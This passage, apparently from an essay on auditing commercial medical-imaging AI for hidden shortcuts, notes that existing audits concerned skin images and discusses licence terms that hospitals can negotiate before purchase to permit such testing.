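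None of these audits began with a surrogate, and all of them concerned skin images. No published study appears to have used a surrogate to find a suspected shortcut and then confirmed it on a commercial product for X-rays, CT or MRI. The skin studies also don't show that a hospital's licence would allow such a test. A licence may forbid edited images, automated queries or the publication of results, and unpacking an app may breach its terms even when it is easy to do. A hospital can best settle these terms before it buys, when it can still ask for written permission to submit edited scans, run enough queries and receive numerical scores instead of labels.
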